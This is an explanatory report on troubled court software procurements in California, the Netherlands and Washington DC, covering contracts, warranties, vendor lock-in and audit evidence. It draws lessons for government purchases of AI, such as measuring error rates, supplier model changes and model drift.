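# Lessons from troubled court technology programmes for government procurement of AI

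## How courts buy software, and what changes when the software is AI

Courts use case management systems to record, schedule and track their cases. Clerks enter filings, judges read case files, and in some places the public can pay fines through the system. Most courts buy the software from a company, and some of the largest purchases have gone badly. Programmes in California, the Netherlands, and England and Wales ran late, caused problems in use or ended with the courts abandoning the software. Governments are now buying artificial intelligence, often through the same procurement offices and with the same kinds of contract. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress.

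### From need to exit

The Superior Court of the District of Columbia, Washington's local trial court, sought a new system in 2018, and its tender is a good guide to how these purchases usually run. The court already had a packaged product, CourtView2, which had replaced 18 separate systems in stages between 2003 and 2006.

A purchase begins with a need, and courts can be vague about theirs. A contributor to the blog Court Technology Bulletin (2020) warned that a court may not know what it wants a new system to do, and that leaders sometimes buy one to settle internal disagreements. Staff then have to turn the need into requirements, which are specific, checkable statements of what the software must do. The Superior Court's project office collected requirements from the court's divisions in 2016 and reviewed them in 2018. The tender that followed, the District of Columbia Courts' *Case Management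 System* (2018), listed 649 requirements, 569 functional and 80 technical.

In a tender (in the US, usually a "request for proposals"), the buyer publishes its requirements and companies bid to meet them. The cheapest bid does not have to win. California's courts may not score software bids on price alone, and under the Judicial Council of California's *Step-by-Step Guide for the Procurement of IT Goods and Services* (2011, revised 2024), cost generally carries half the points. Evaluators open the sealed prices only after scoring everything else.

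The contract then settles price, dates and rights. Data rights are the terms on who may use, copy and move the data, outputs and code. Warranties are the supplier's promises about the product, and in software they tend to be limited. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, noted in *Contracting Digital Services for Courts* (2022) that digital contracts rarely promise that a product is fit for a particular use. Contracts may also give the supplier control over changes, so a court may need the supplier's consent even to alter a font.

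Before the buyer takes delivery and pays, the system must pass an acceptance test. Careful buyers also set exit criteria, written conditions that must be met before a release or rollout goes ahead. Under a similar condition at the Superior Court, eight named document workflows, including small claims and probate, had to be in place before go-live, when a system starts handling real cases. Acceptance commonly starts the warranty period, during which the supplier repairs defects at its own expense, so the buyer can end up paying to fix a fault that the test misses and that appears after the warranty ends. Large court systems often go live first at an early adopter site, a court that uses the new system before the others so that problems appear before wider use. When the software cannot do what the work requires, staff use a workaround, a manual process such as keeping a separate spreadsheet.

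Maintenance lasts far longer than any of this, because software has to be updated when laws change. In February 2021 whistleblowers revealed that software at the Arizona Department of Corrections could not handle a change in sentencing policy and was keeping hundreds of people in prison past their release dates. According to the National Center for State Courts, the system had cost the state $24 million, and many reported bugs went unrepaired because the department had not bought enough programming hours from the supplier. After an error like that, someone has to carry out a look-back review, a search through past cases for the harm it did.

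Courts also need to plan for the end of a system, and the best time to do so is before signing the contract, according to *Exiting technology projects* (2022), a booklet that the consultancy Small Scale wrote with the National Center. One of its questions is whether the court can export all its data in bulk, free, in a usable format, without the supplier's help. The Superior Court went further and required an escrow agreement, under which an independent third party holds the supplier's source code and the court receives it within thirty days if the supplier closes or stops supporting the product.

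### Who pays when the work overruns

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers a defined result for a sum agreed beforehand. This places "maximum risk" on the contractor, according to *16.202-1 Description* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rules. If the work costs more than the price, the supplier must generally finish at a loss or default, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* (2010). Default still leaves the buyer without a system. To guard against this, the Superior Court, which wanted a firm fixed price, required a performance bond, a financial guarantee for the full contract sum. A bond does not protect a buyer that specified the wrong thing, because the supplier owes only what the requirements describe and can charge for changes.

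Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays hourly rates plus materials, so it bears the risk of overruns up to the contract's ceiling. Because the supplier has no profit motive to work efficiently, the FAR requires government staff to supervise the work. The buyer also bears the risk of rising costs under a cost-reimbursement contract, which repays the supplier's allowable costs up to a stated total.

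Buyers accept that risk partly because of how programmers now work. In agile development, a team builds software in short cycles and revises it after feedback, instead of fixing everything at the start. GAO says in its *Agile Assessment Guide* (2023) that this reduces the risk of funding a programme that fails or produces outdated technology. Agile development is hard to combine with a fixed price, because the supplier needs definite requirements to set a price at the outset. Jaquith (2021), a writer on government contracting, argues that the preference for fixed prices has led to decades of "wildly over-specified" software tenders.

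18F, a former federal software team, described the alternative in *Buying custom software development services*, a guide that current and former federal employees now publish unofficially. The buyer states objectives instead of a long list of functions and pays by the hour, up to a ceiling, for at most three years. At the end of each cycle, the supplier must put tested, documented, secure code into a repository that the government owns. If the work is poor, the buyer stops assigning more and keeps the code it has. 18F's sample budget for a nine-person team is about $1.96 million a year, and it advises keeping projects below $10 million. The guide relies on 18F's own experience and does not compare outcomes under the two kinds of contract.

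US federal policy has since moved the other way. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of 30 April, made fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies. Officials must justify any other type of contract in writing, and at most agencies the head must approve one worth more than $10 million. According to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026), revised purchasing rules to this effect applied from 15 July, with exceptions that include research and emergencies. Agencies can therefore still use hourly contracts of the size 18F recommends, but with a written justification. State courts buy under their own rules.

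Under either kind of contract, the buyer can pay a third party for independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether the software meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. Software can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a screen may capture every required field and still be too slow for a clerk to fill in while a judge is speaking. Much depends on who receives the third party's reports, since project managers have reasons to withhold bad news.

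### How a buyer comes to depend on its supplier

Vendor lock-in means a buyer depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much or take too long. By 2018 the Superior Court had used one product for about 15 years, and its tender contains most of the usual causes of lock-in.

Data formats were one source of dependence, because a bidder replacing the court's existing document store would have to convert every document and image in it. Interfaces, the links through which two systems exchange data, were another, because they ran through a messaging platform that belonged to the old product and that bidders could not count on reusing. The same supplier also provided the tools for public access and online payment, and it held the licences for the document store on the court's behalf. The court had spent considerable time and money tuning its rules for processing documents, and a new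 supplier would have to learn those rules and replicate the workflows. Habits also played a part, as the court system had about 1,200 employees and roughly 750 form templates in active use. This sort of dependence tends to grow because buying linked products from one company is convenient.

### Courts as customers

A ministry can order its staff to use a new system, but court administrators usually have to persuade judges to change how they work, because judges decide cases free from instruction. The limits of that independence differ between countries. Purchasing authority can also be divided among judicial bodies. In California, each has its own power to buy, according to the Judicial Council of California, while one department holds most of that power for the executive branch.

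Courts also exchange records with bodies they do not control, such as police, prosecutors and prisons. In Washington, one office prosecutes felonies and another handles violations of the city code, and court staff enter warrants and protection orders into a law enforcement database. The District of Columbia Courts therefore required each replacement interface to carry at least the same data as the old one, without interruption, and to send a notification when a transmission failed. Court records have legal force, so police can arrest someone on a warrant that a clerk should have cancelled.

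A court also cannot choose its users. Anyone who is sued has to deal with whatever software the court bought. The National Center for State Courts gives the example of an online form with a mandatory address field, which can stop a homeless person from answering a complaint. Procedure comes from statutes and court rules, so a standard product seldom fits. The Center's *ODR RFI Toolkit*, a guide to buying online dispute resolution, lists costly customisation as one result. But 18F warned in *De-risking Government Technology* that customising a packaged product raises the risk that the project fails. Courts often have to choose between a standard product that does not match their rules and a customised one that nobody else uses.

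### What an audit can establish

Much of what outsiders know about troubled programmes comes from audit offices. These offices examine how public bodies spend money and report to the legislature, which keeps them separate from the managers they examine. GAO describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and California and the United Kingdom also have audit offices. Auditors read contracts and internal papers, interview officials and compare what they find with a standard, such as a law, official guidance or the programme's own plan. Their reports are strong evidence of what a project cost, what managers knew and which steps they skipped.

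The reports are weaker on causes. An auditor can establish that a project had no independent checker and that it failed, but cannot rerun it with one. Auditors also tend to examine projects that someone has already complained about, so projects that went well seldom get a report. GAO's study of AI purchases covers 13 acquisitions and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. GAO calls this sample "nongeneralizable", so the findings describe those purchases and do not provide a failure rate for the government as a whole. Many of the findings are statements by officials, which GAO checked against documents in some cases. The work ran from October 2024 to April 2026, which is a long time in the AI market.

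### What is different about AI

A government that buys AI goes through the same stages as when it buys other software, from identifying a need to ending the contract, under the same contract law. But AI behaves differently from other software in three ways.

Nobody can write down in advance everything an AI system will do. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and the software either meets a requirement such as "queue the message if the other system is down" or does not. A machine-learning system infers its rules from data, and a buyer learns how well it works by measuring its error rate on a set of test cases, which should be large and representative. Even if a system answers 100 representative test questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 300 wrong answers to 10,000 real questions.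 Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. Ordinary software contains undiscovered bugs too, but a bug breaks a written rule, and a programmer who finds it can usually repair that one fault, whereas an error rate of 2 per cent may be exactly what the buyer agreed to.

The supplier can also alter the product after acceptance. A model change is a supplier's update, replacement or retirement of the AI model beneath a system. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, in which the supplier provides the AI and its outputs on a continuing basis. Commercial developers update their models all the time, so a service's answers can change while its name and contract stay the same. Suppliers of ordinary hosted software also issue updates, but they can list the functions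 they altered. An update to a model may improve one kind of answer and worsen another, and the supplier may not know until someone tests for it. Reliability can also decline over time when the supplier hasn't changed the model, for instance because people start asking different questions. GAO calls declining reliability "model drift".

AI errors are also often harder to notice. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write fluent prose whether or not the content is true. They sometimes present a false statement as fact, which is called a hallucination, and an invented court address reads just like a real one. Conventional software can fail silently too, as it did when documents dropped out of view in English tribunal cases, but it often shows an error message or an empty field. People usually ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer, as with the bereaved relatives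 for whom Alaska's courts built a probate assistant, so they are poorly placed to spot a mistake.

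## California: the Court Case Management System, 2003 to 2012

In 2003 the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, ordered a single case management system for all 58 of the state's trial courts, the county superior courts. The council's staff agency, the Administrative Office of the Courts, ran the project. In March 2012 the council voted to halt the rollout, before the finished system had gone live anywhere. The fullest account of the project's troubles is the California State Auditor's *Administrative Office of the Courts* (2011), an audit that state legislators requested while the software was still in development.

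### From 200 systems to one

In the late 1990s the state took over the funding of trial courts from local government and inherited a mix of software. By the Administrative Office's count, the courts were running more than 200 different case management systems in 2002, and some had outdated software and poor technical support. The office first tried to use commercial products, and from 2000 it offered to certify systems that could handle every type of case. Five suppliers came forward, four withdrew, and the fifth could not meet the requirements. In 2002 the office relaxed the requirements and certified five suppliers as a stopgap.

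The office's director told the auditors that Governor Gray Davis had insisted on a single statewide system and would not support funding for anything else. In 2002 four large Southern California courts (Los Angeles, Orange, San Diego and Ventura) agreed to work with the office towards such a system, and the council's order followed a year later.

The work began as three systems. BearingPoint, a consultancy, built one for criminal and traffic cases, and Deloitte won the contract for civil cases in December 2003. A third was to cover family and juvenile cases. The criminal system went live only in Fresno, in July 2006, although the office had planned to install it in as many as ten courts. Six courts adopted the civil system, but Los Angeles used it in only four of the 282 courtrooms that heard civil cases. In 2007 the office stopped installing the criminal system and decided to build a single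 new system for all case types, the California Court Case Management System (CCMS). It would reuse the civil system's design and functions from both the civil and criminal systems.

The office later described this as an iterative approach, in which staff learned from two small systems before building the large one. The California State Auditor found no documents from the time to support that account. Presentations from 2003 and 2004 showed three systems running side by side behind a common interface. The office had spent about $109 million developing and installing the first two, and CCMS would cost another $199 million to develop. The office estimated that reusing the criminal system's functions had saved $12.3 million, but it never answered the auditor's request for a similar analysis of the civil system.

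### A business case after $217 million

California's executive departments had to write a feasibility study, including a cost-benefit analysis, before starting a large software project, but the courts did not. In 2004 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on spending, recommended holding the court project to the same practices. The state's chief information officer, J. Clark Kelso, disagreed, and legislators settled for an annual report on spending.

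Kelso, the former information officer, told the auditors that the Administrative Office did not know at the outset what the courts wanted and had no agreement that they would accept a system it created. He saw no sense in planning one large rollout on that basis, and said the state's feasibility process often failed to produce successful projects anyway. The California State Auditor rejected this argument. It is a fair objection to writing a long plan before anyone understands the work, but a poor reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars without checking whether the courts would use the system.

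The office eventually commissioned a business case, which a consultant delivered in December 2007. By June of that year, the project had already cost $217 million, and the office had signed an amendment committing $59 million more to build CCMS. The consultant described the advantages of having all 58 courts on the system but did not examine whether the project was worth doing. The auditor concluded that the office appeared to have commissioned the study to justify decisions it had already made. Even on the study's figures, a complete rollout would bring net benefits of $78 million a year after subtracting the office's support costs. At a total cost of $1.9 billion, the state would need about 24 years to recover its money, without counting delays or interest. By comparison, the District of Columbia's court was seeking to replace its system after about 15 years.

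According to *Administrative Office of the Courts* (2012), the California State Auditor's follow-up on the audit's recommendations, a proper cost-benefit analysis arrived on 22 February 2011. That was two weeks after the audit and eight years after the council's order.

The cost estimates had climbed in the meantime. The first, $260 million in 2004, assumed that every participating court would have the system by fiscal year 2008–09. It left out $21 million already spent and the cost of installation at 16 courts that the office then expected to keep their own software. Between 2005 and 2007 the office updated its estimate 14 times, with figures ranging from $357 million to $490 million. In January 2007 it told legislators that completion would slip by two years, but did not add the cost of the two extra years to its internal figure. That October a consultant put the total at $1.6 billion.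 By January 2010 the office's own estimate was $1.9 billion, with completion in 2015–16.

In April 2008 the Administrative Office of the Courts reported costs of $466 million to the Legislature, while its internal estimate for the whole project was $1.587 billion. The report covered only past spending and the next year or so, which was all the law required. At a hearing in August 2010, an official gave the cost as $1.3 billion, leaving out $557 million for the criminal system and for support of the other two systems. The Judicial Council defended this figure, arguing that running costs are not project costs. It said the estimate had risen because the project had grown, with links to police, prosecutors and other agencies increasing from 92 to 121. The California State Auditor replied that the office had known since 2004 that the project would cover every type of case. None of the estimates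 included the courts' own costs. Seven courts reported spending nearly $44 million on staff, equipment and consultants for the two early systems, on top of $49 million they had paid Deloitte directly.

### One contract, 102 amendments

Deloitte's original contract covered only the civil system, for $33 million. The office then used the same contract for nearly everything else, as its records show:

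| Year | Amendments | Added to contract ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | original contract | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| 2004 | 0 | 0 | 33.1 |
| 2005 | 5 | 11.3 | 44.4 |
| 2006 | 32 | 49.6 | 94.0 |
| 2007 | 34 | 134.9 | 228.9 |
| 2008 | 19 | 70.0 | 298.9 |
| 2009 | 10 | 8.5 | 307.4 |
| 2010 | 2 | 3.0 | 310.5 |

More than four-fifths of the growth came in three years. The office added installation of the civil system at six courts, took over the criminal system from BearingPoint, and in June 2007 added the development of CCMS itself. Some of the money paid for changes of plan. The office set aside nearly $35 million to install and support the criminal system, but several of the amendments for this work only suspended it at courts that would never receive the system. By 2009 the office had lost track of the contract's value, and an amendment that September cut the total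 by nearly $43 million to correct it, which partly explains that year's small increase.

The Judicial Council argued that the contract was careful. Deloitte worked for a fixed price on each item, and the office held back 10 or 15 per cent of every invoice until final acceptance. To avoid committing itself to unknown costs, the office signed an amendment only once it could define the work. By the council's count, 74 of the 102 amendments covered installations that the courts themselves paid for or improvements that they had requested. The California State Auditor answered that it knew of no best practice that involved planning for so many amendments, and that the number showed the office did not understand the project's full scope.

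Each amendment may well have had a clear price, and the council was right that this is safer than signing for everything at the start. But nothing limited how much work the office could add, and no one outside the courts had to approve the additions. The courts were exempt from the executive branch rule that the Department of General Services must approve any amendment extending a contract by a year or more, which was meant partly to protect competition.

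Each amendment also gave Deloitte experience that nobody else had. By 2010 its staff had built the civil system, supported the criminal one, installed software in several courts and written most of CCMS. An assistant director at the office acknowledged that the most practical way to install CCMS without Deloitte would be another amendment, paying Deloitte to hand over what it knew. In 2008 the office had asked for bids to install the system statewide. It received two and chose Deloitte's, although it was $100 million higher, citing price, experience and other factors. A draft contract from 2009 would have paid Deloitte $600 million for what the auditor's technical adviser, Catalysis Group, called essentially a supporting role. The office and the courts would have had to do many of the critical tasks, including preparing old data for transfer. The office never signed the contract because it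 did not have the money.

In 2010 the office tried to reduce its dependence on Deloitte. It paid the company to assess the three courts chosen as early adopter sites (San Diego, Ventura and San Luis Obispo), and planned to use the resulting documents to install the system itself or to bargain with other companies. Catalysis Group found that the contract amendment required only high-level plans, without the detail another installer would need. The office did not depend on Deloitte for everything. In autumn 2009 its own staff took over support of the criminal system at lower cost, and the council reported that Fresno was satisfied. But that system was finished and ran at one court, so taking it over was much easier than installing an unfinished system at 58 courts.

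### The warranty that ended before go-live

Deloitte's 12-month warranty on the civil system began in November 2005, when the company completed the software. San Diego and Ventura spent much of the following year on acceptance testing. The California State Auditor found that no court had gone live before the warranty ended in November 2006. San Diego and Orange started using the system that month, according to the dates they gave the auditor, and the other four courts had followed by 2008.

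Deloitte fixed 8,415 defects in nine releases between 2006 and 2010. It had fixed 2,953 of them by December 2006, and the Administrative Office of the Courts treated those as covered by the warranty. Deloitte fixed the other 5,462, about 65 per cent, after that date. A further 858 defects were still open in January 2011.

These numbers do not show how much the state overpaid. The office said that some of the open items might be requests for improvements, which no warranty would cover, and the same may be true of some later fixes. The auditor did not estimate how much the short warranty cost the state. It found 26 amendments, worth $17 million, for new releases of the criminal and civil systems, and judged the short warranty a possible cause of several amendments that dealt with software flaws.

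A year of testing by two courts did not show whether the civil system was stable, although the office's project director for the system thought it should have been enough. The part of the system that captured minute orders passed its tests. Minute orders are the written records of what a court officially did in a hearing, and clerks produce them constantly. Once San Diego and Sacramento were using the system fully, this part slowed their staff, and San Diego reported serious problems in processing cases. The office blamed Deloitte's testing strategy, which was an accepted one but had missed deeper weaknesses in the software. Deloitte repaired the fault without charge even though the warranty had ended. The releases meant to fix it reached the courts in October 2009, nearly three years after the first court had gone live.

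The office could have started the warranty at go-live, or extended it when the courts fell behind. Officials said an extension would have been expensive, which is plausible because suppliers charge for the risk that a buyer is slow. For CCMS, the office negotiated better terms, under which the 12-month warranty would begin when a court first used the system or eight months after acceptance, whichever came first. This only partly solved the problem. On the schedule the council gave in January 2011, courts would have had about three months of live use before the warranty ended, and any further delay would have shortened that period.

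### Independent checking, bought late

The Administrative Office had no independent verification and validation when it chose its suppliers. It first hired a firm to do this, Sjoberg Evashenk Consulting, in April 2004, four months after Deloitte had started on the civil system. That engagement ended when Deloitte completed the software in November 2005, so there was no independent checking when the courts went live. The criminal system never had any. The firm returned in July 2007, a month after the CCMS amendment, with the added task of independent project oversight, which means reviewing how the buyer manages the project, including its schedule, budget and handling of risks.

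Because the firm did both tasks, it would have had to review its own work. For both tasks together, its staff charged hours equal to about 60 per cent of one person's time. A state finance system of similar cost had almost three people doing the same work, even though that system was still in the planning stage. The contract called for a statistically valid sample of the program code, but Deloitte picked the files the firm reviewed. The firm also could not see Deloitte's detailed internal schedule, and until October 2010 it could not use the tool that linked each requirement to its tests.

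Even so, the firm reported serious problems in October 2007. It said that the office seemed to have given Deloitte too much control, that the office and the courts had little experience of managing such projects, and that problems stayed unresolved for too long. The office could decide who read the firm's reports, even when they criticised its own managers. Its product director objected to the October report, and the committees of judges and court executives overseeing the project did not see it at the time. The office sent them no monthly reports from November 2007 to April 2008. It told the auditors that the reports were too technical for committee members and needed a better format, but Catalysis Group found only minor differences between the reports from before and after the gap.

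The firm raised 13 concerns between July 2007 and October 2010. Catalysis Group judged that the office had dealt properly with six. Of the other seven, it had closed four without a proper answer and two with an unclear one, and had taken no action on the last. The four were the most important:

- In July 2007 the firm warned that the schedule was too tight. The office closed the point in June 2009 by accepting the risk, because it could change neither the schedule nor the budget.
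- Two warnings, in September and October 2007, concerned gaps in gathering requirements and poor records of the design sessions. The office took some steps and then closed both in 2008, since the design was nearly finished.
- In April 2008 the firm reported that the requirements themselves were unclear. The office closed this in June 2009, on the basis that early testing would show how large the problem was.

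In December 2009, staff from the Administrative Office tested the combined parts of CCMS and found four to five times as many errors as Deloitte had reported. Deloitte added four senior managers and replanned the work. The core of the system was delayed by seven months and the rest, including the interfaces with other agencies, by ten.

The Judicial Council said the delay arose because Deloitte had knowingly taken a risk by writing code before the design was final, not because of weak oversight. It also maintained that its own staff, working alongside the firm, had provided enough checking. The California State Auditor replied that it had never blamed the delay on weak oversight. It had said only that a proper response to the warnings might have revealed the problems sooner. That is hard to prove, but the timing supports it, because the warnings about requirements came more than a year before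 the tests failed. The staff could show no plan for their own checking and no reports from it.

The council accepted nearly all of the auditor's 26 recommendations, at least in part. It rejected outright only the recommendation to have an independent consultant examine CCMS before the early adopter sites received it. The council cited some 19,000 test scripts and strict exit criteria, which allowed no defect that disabled the system or any component, and at most 50 minor defects. The auditor replied that nobody could know the system's quality until at least one court was using it in full, a point the minute orders also illustrate.

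### What the courts thought of it

The audit also included a survey of all 58 courts. The responses are the opinions of the courts' chief administrators, who had budgets and habits to defend. The answers differed fairly clearly by court size.

The three smaller courts with an early system, Fresno, San Joaquin and Ventura, were mostly pleased. Fresno and San Joaquin had been running old software that they thought was in serious danger of failing. Fresno's new system crashed regularly for two years before becoming stable, and San Joaquin's staff found theirs faster than the old one. Both courts relied on the state's data centre in Arizona because they could not afford the equipment and staff to run the software themselves, and they liked having someone else make the changes that new laws required.

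Among the four large courts, Sacramento had to add nearly 14 staff to its civil operations, an increase of 38 per cent, mainly to enter data that its old system had not needed. Los Angeles said the extra data entry made people wait longer at the counter. Orange and San Diego had to write their own add-ons to restore lost functions, but they also reported gains. Orange stopped keeping paper case files, and its clerks processed cases faster. Orange and San Diego both ran the software on their own machines and said they would not move to the data centre unless it matched their current performance. Los Angeles, which handled 29 per cent of the state's caseload, and Sacramento told the California State Auditor that they would not adopt CCMS until the office dealt with their concerns.

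Among the 51 courts that had neither early system, 32 expected their existing software to serve them for the foreseeable future, and 18 said it met all their needs. Only 12 were broadly positive about CCMS or raised no difficulties. The Kern County court said it would refuse the system as proposed. The small Butte County court worried that the largest courts had driven the design and that the system would be too complex to pay for itself there. The Judicial Council could legally impose the system on all of them, but a large court that did not want it could make the rollout very difficult.

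The council's strongest argument was that the civil system worked. By January 2011 it was handling 25 per cent of the state's civil filings and had processed more than seven million. The survey partly supports this argument. A shared system was a real improvement for courts whose own software was failing, but the office was also asking many other courts to give up software that worked.

### The halt, and the bill

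By the time of the audit, the office had found $86.2 million to install CCMS at the three early adopter sites, but it needed roughly $1 billion for the whole state and had no source of funds for the other 55 courts. The state was in a budget crisis, and the council had already moved more than $200 million from technology to the courts' running costs.

Deloitte still finished the software, and the office accepted CCMS on 28 November 2011. Four months later the Judicial Council voted to stop the rollout, probably for lack of money, given the funding gap the auditor had described a year before. The vote made many of the audit's recommendations irrelevant, according to the California State Auditor's *Administrative Office of the Courts* (2013), a second follow-up, but others still applied to future projects. The Administrative Office said it would require a business case for every medium or large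 project, covering the costs of alternatives and the likely spending by courts and other agencies.

The full cost was probably well over half a billion dollars, though neither published total covers the whole period. The auditor counted $407 million up to June 2010, including the $49 million that courts had paid Deloitte but not the $44 million they spent themselves. The Judicial Council estimated about $545 million by the end of June 2011, and work continued for another nine months before the vote. Seven courts were using one of the early systems, but no court used CCMS itself, which the office had expected to cost $199 million to develop.

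No statewide replacement followed. In its responses for the 2013 follow-up, the Administrative Office said that it expected no medium or large projects in the budget climate at the time. Courts with ageing software had to find their own replacements, and some later bought Odyssey, a packaged product already used in other states.

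## The Netherlands: the KEI programme and its smaller successor

In 2013, the Dutch judiciary began to replace its software and its rules of procedure together under a programme called KEI, short for Kwaliteit en Innovatie (Quality and Innovation). The Ministry of Security and Justice prepared the new procedural law. The Council for the Judiciary, the national body that supervises how the courts manage their work, took charge of the software.

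Parliament passed the law in 2016. It gave civil cases a simple standard procedure, with one round of written statements, a hearing and a judgment, and it let judges manage cases more firmly. It also required parties in civil and administrative cases to file electronically. People without a professional representative could keep using paper, according to a consultation text on the government site Internetconsultatie.nl. The Council wanted main proceedings to take 40 per cent less time. Judges would spend at least as long on each case as before, and the time would be saved by cutting the weeks in which a file waits for someone's next step.

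### The budget and the bill

In June 2013 the Council expected the programme to cost €60 million and then save the courts €55 million a year. By December 2014 it expected to spend about €200 million and save €54 million a year from 2020, according to the Council's *Toelichting op de businesscase van het programma Kwaliteit en Innovatie*, a note explaining the change. Digital courtrooms and similar equipment would cost about another €55 million. Some of the increase came from projects the Council had moved into KEI, such as criminal cases and the supervision of bankruptcies. Much of the rest paid for things the 2013 study had missed or underestimated, including 15 local teams to prepare the courts.

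The Boston Consulting Group wrote both studies, so the Dutch had a cost-benefit analysis years earlier in their programme than California did. But the Council regarded digitalisation as unavoidable and did not base its decision to invest on the analysis. In the analysis, KEI's benefits to society came to €266 million a year, mostly from faster cases. The Council put the sums at stake in contested cases at about €20 billion and counted a 7 per cent annual cost of capital for each day saved, so its figure of roughly €225 million a year for faster cases implies that cases would be about two months shorter. The estimate looks generous, because money in dispute rarely lies idle during a lawsuit.

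By the end of 2017 the Council had invested just under €100 million in KEI's software and a similar sum in the rest of the programme, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Programma Kwaliteit en Innovatie* (2017), which gives the last official total. The trade publication Computable reported that the bill had passed €200 million by mid-2018, and the legal news site Advocatie compared it with an estimate of €7 million from 2012, before the first business case. The 2014 budget is a more useful comparison. It allowed about €77 million for one-off IT work up to 2017, so if that covers the same work as the €100 million, the courts had overspent by almost a third. They also had much less software than planned, and the software for civil and administrative cases was about a year and a half behind schedule.

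The delay hurt the judiciary more because the government had already cut its budget by €32 million starting in 2016, and the Council had planned to cover the cut with savings from KEI. In 2017 the Council's reserves fell below zero, and it needed an extra €20 million for 2018.

### January 2018

In September 2016 lawyers began filing a few commercial claims in the new system, in a voluntary test at two early adopters, the district courts of Gelderland and Midden-Nederland (Central Netherlands). On 1 September 2017 digital filing became compulsory there for claims in which the parties must have a lawyer. By mid-December lawyers had filed just over 400 cases under the new obligation, and the Council reported no major problems. National rollout was due on 1 April 2018, but the bar wanted to see some cases reach a hearing first, and the two courts needed many improvements to the system, especially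 for tracking the progress of cases.

The same progress report contained the finding that ended the programme. Deloitte, the firm that had built California's system, had reviewed KEI's architecture and concluded that the Council had to revise both the architecture and its choice of IT products to get reliable, maintainable systems that could grow. Deloitte still thought the software sound enough for a national rollout of the first civil and administrative releases. On 30 January 2018 Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, sent the report to parliament. He called the finding worrying and said nobody could now plan the later releases.

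On 10 April the Council announced a "reset" in a letter to the minister, *Reset digitalisering van de Rechtspraak* (2018). A supplier had told the Council that several products in the system were at the end of their life, and that it would still maintain them but not develop them further. The Council no longer knew whether a national rollout was responsible. In July Dekker told parliament that the rollout would not happen.

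The Council had developed KEI with its own IT organisation to keep the knowledge in house. This avoided the kind of dependence California had on one builder, but the Council's staff built on commercial products and had no say over when a supplier would retire them. Building in house also raised costs. The Boston Consulting Group attributed 35 per cent of the cost overrun to lower productivity than expected, partly because an organisation used to maintaining systems had to learn to develop them. Each employee also cost 4 per cent more than the 2014 plan had assumed. About 60 per cent of the overrun came from underestimating the work in 2014. For instance, the planners had set no maximum response times and had not established what bailiffs, lawyers and public agencies would need to connect their own systems.

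### Courts, Council and IT organisation

In February, at Dekker's urging, the Council had asked outside experts how it had lost control. Three reviewers read parts of a set of more than 5,000 pages, interviewed 16 people and delivered TRConsult's *Quick scan Review KEI* (2018) on 5 April. They praised what already worked but concluded that some basic conditions for a programme of this size had been missing from the start.

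The reviewers' main complaint was that the courts lacked ownership of the programme, meaning a willingness to treat it as their own and put up with some inconvenience for it. The courts had not agreed on common ways of working before development began, because everyone expected the new law to simplify procedure for them. As the programme became more complicated, ownership shifted towards the IT organisation. Court staff saw KEI as a one-time chance to get every function they wanted, and nobody in the programme could refuse them.

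The IT organisation was new to development, and the reviewers judged that neither the courts nor the Council had the experience to run such a complex programme. They advised hiring outside experts for both the client and the builder. Agile development made the lack of experience a bigger problem, because it leaves many decisions to the people doing the work, and nobody had worked out what it would require of them.

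It was also unclear who could make decisions in KEI, which had at least four layers of management without clear mandates. Dutch courts are in principle self-governing, and the Council told the minister that the law on judicial organisation relies heavily on consultation and consensus. No one had the power to settle disputes between the courts and the IT organisation. The ministry had helped to build support while the KEI legislation was being prepared, but had since withdrawn to a supervisory role.

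The reviewers found the list of risks "more than in order". The Council had also received ten outside studies in two years, from firms including Gartner, EY and Deloitte, and had not responded adequately to them. In California, managers had withheld critical reports from the project's oversight committees. The Dutch programme had plenty of warnings but, under pressure to deliver, repeatedly put the next release first.

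The evidence for these findings is uneven. The Council chose the documents and proposed all but one of the interviewees, who were mainly Council members, managers, consultants and ministry officials. None was a court president. The court boards disputed the finding on ownership, and the Council conceded that the boards might not have had enough chance to contribute. The criticism of the courts therefore rests largely on what other people said about them. The findings on mandates and unanswered warnings are firmer, because the Council broadly accepted them even though they reflected badly on it.

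Dekker wrote to parliament on 13 April that the review had left him "very shocked". The minister said he would not agree to further spending until the Council, the courts and the IT organisation agreed on their goals, the right people held the key posts, and responsibilities were clear.

In June the same reviewers examined the Council's first response, an IT governance plan. Haverkamp, Froger and Rodrigues (2018), in *Vervolg Review op de strategische IT Governance*, thought the plan sound and welcomed the court presidents' support for it. But it covered only one of six technical improvements they had wanted the Council to make together. The others were architecture, cooperation between courts and IT, staff competence, project management and quality assurance. The reviewers saw no coherent reset and no breakthrough on ownership, and urged "no words, but deeds". Less than three months had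 passed since their first report, so the complaint is better evidence of the Council's priorities than of its eventual results. The Council replied that it had brought governance forward because it had little time.

### Did KEI fail?

Early in 2018, shortly before the reset, Judge Dory Reiling defended the programme in a blog post. Reiling had worked on it as product owner for civil procedure, deciding what developers should build next. The post used a test from the parliamentary hearings on government IT, under which a project fails if nobody puts its software into use, but not merely because it is delayed or its costs rise. KEI's first systems had been in use since 2015. Planning an asylum hearing now took hours instead of weeks, and one commercial claim had gone from filing to conclusion within seven weeks.

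The record supports much of this, but the results differ sharply by type of case:

| Type of case | Start of digital work | New procedural law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy supervision | Late 2015 | None | 75 per cent of files digital by December 2017 |
| Asylum and immigration detention | Pilot from 2015, compulsory nationwide from June 2017 | Yes, after about two years of pilot use | More than 16,000 cases by December 2017, and still compulsory after KEI ended |
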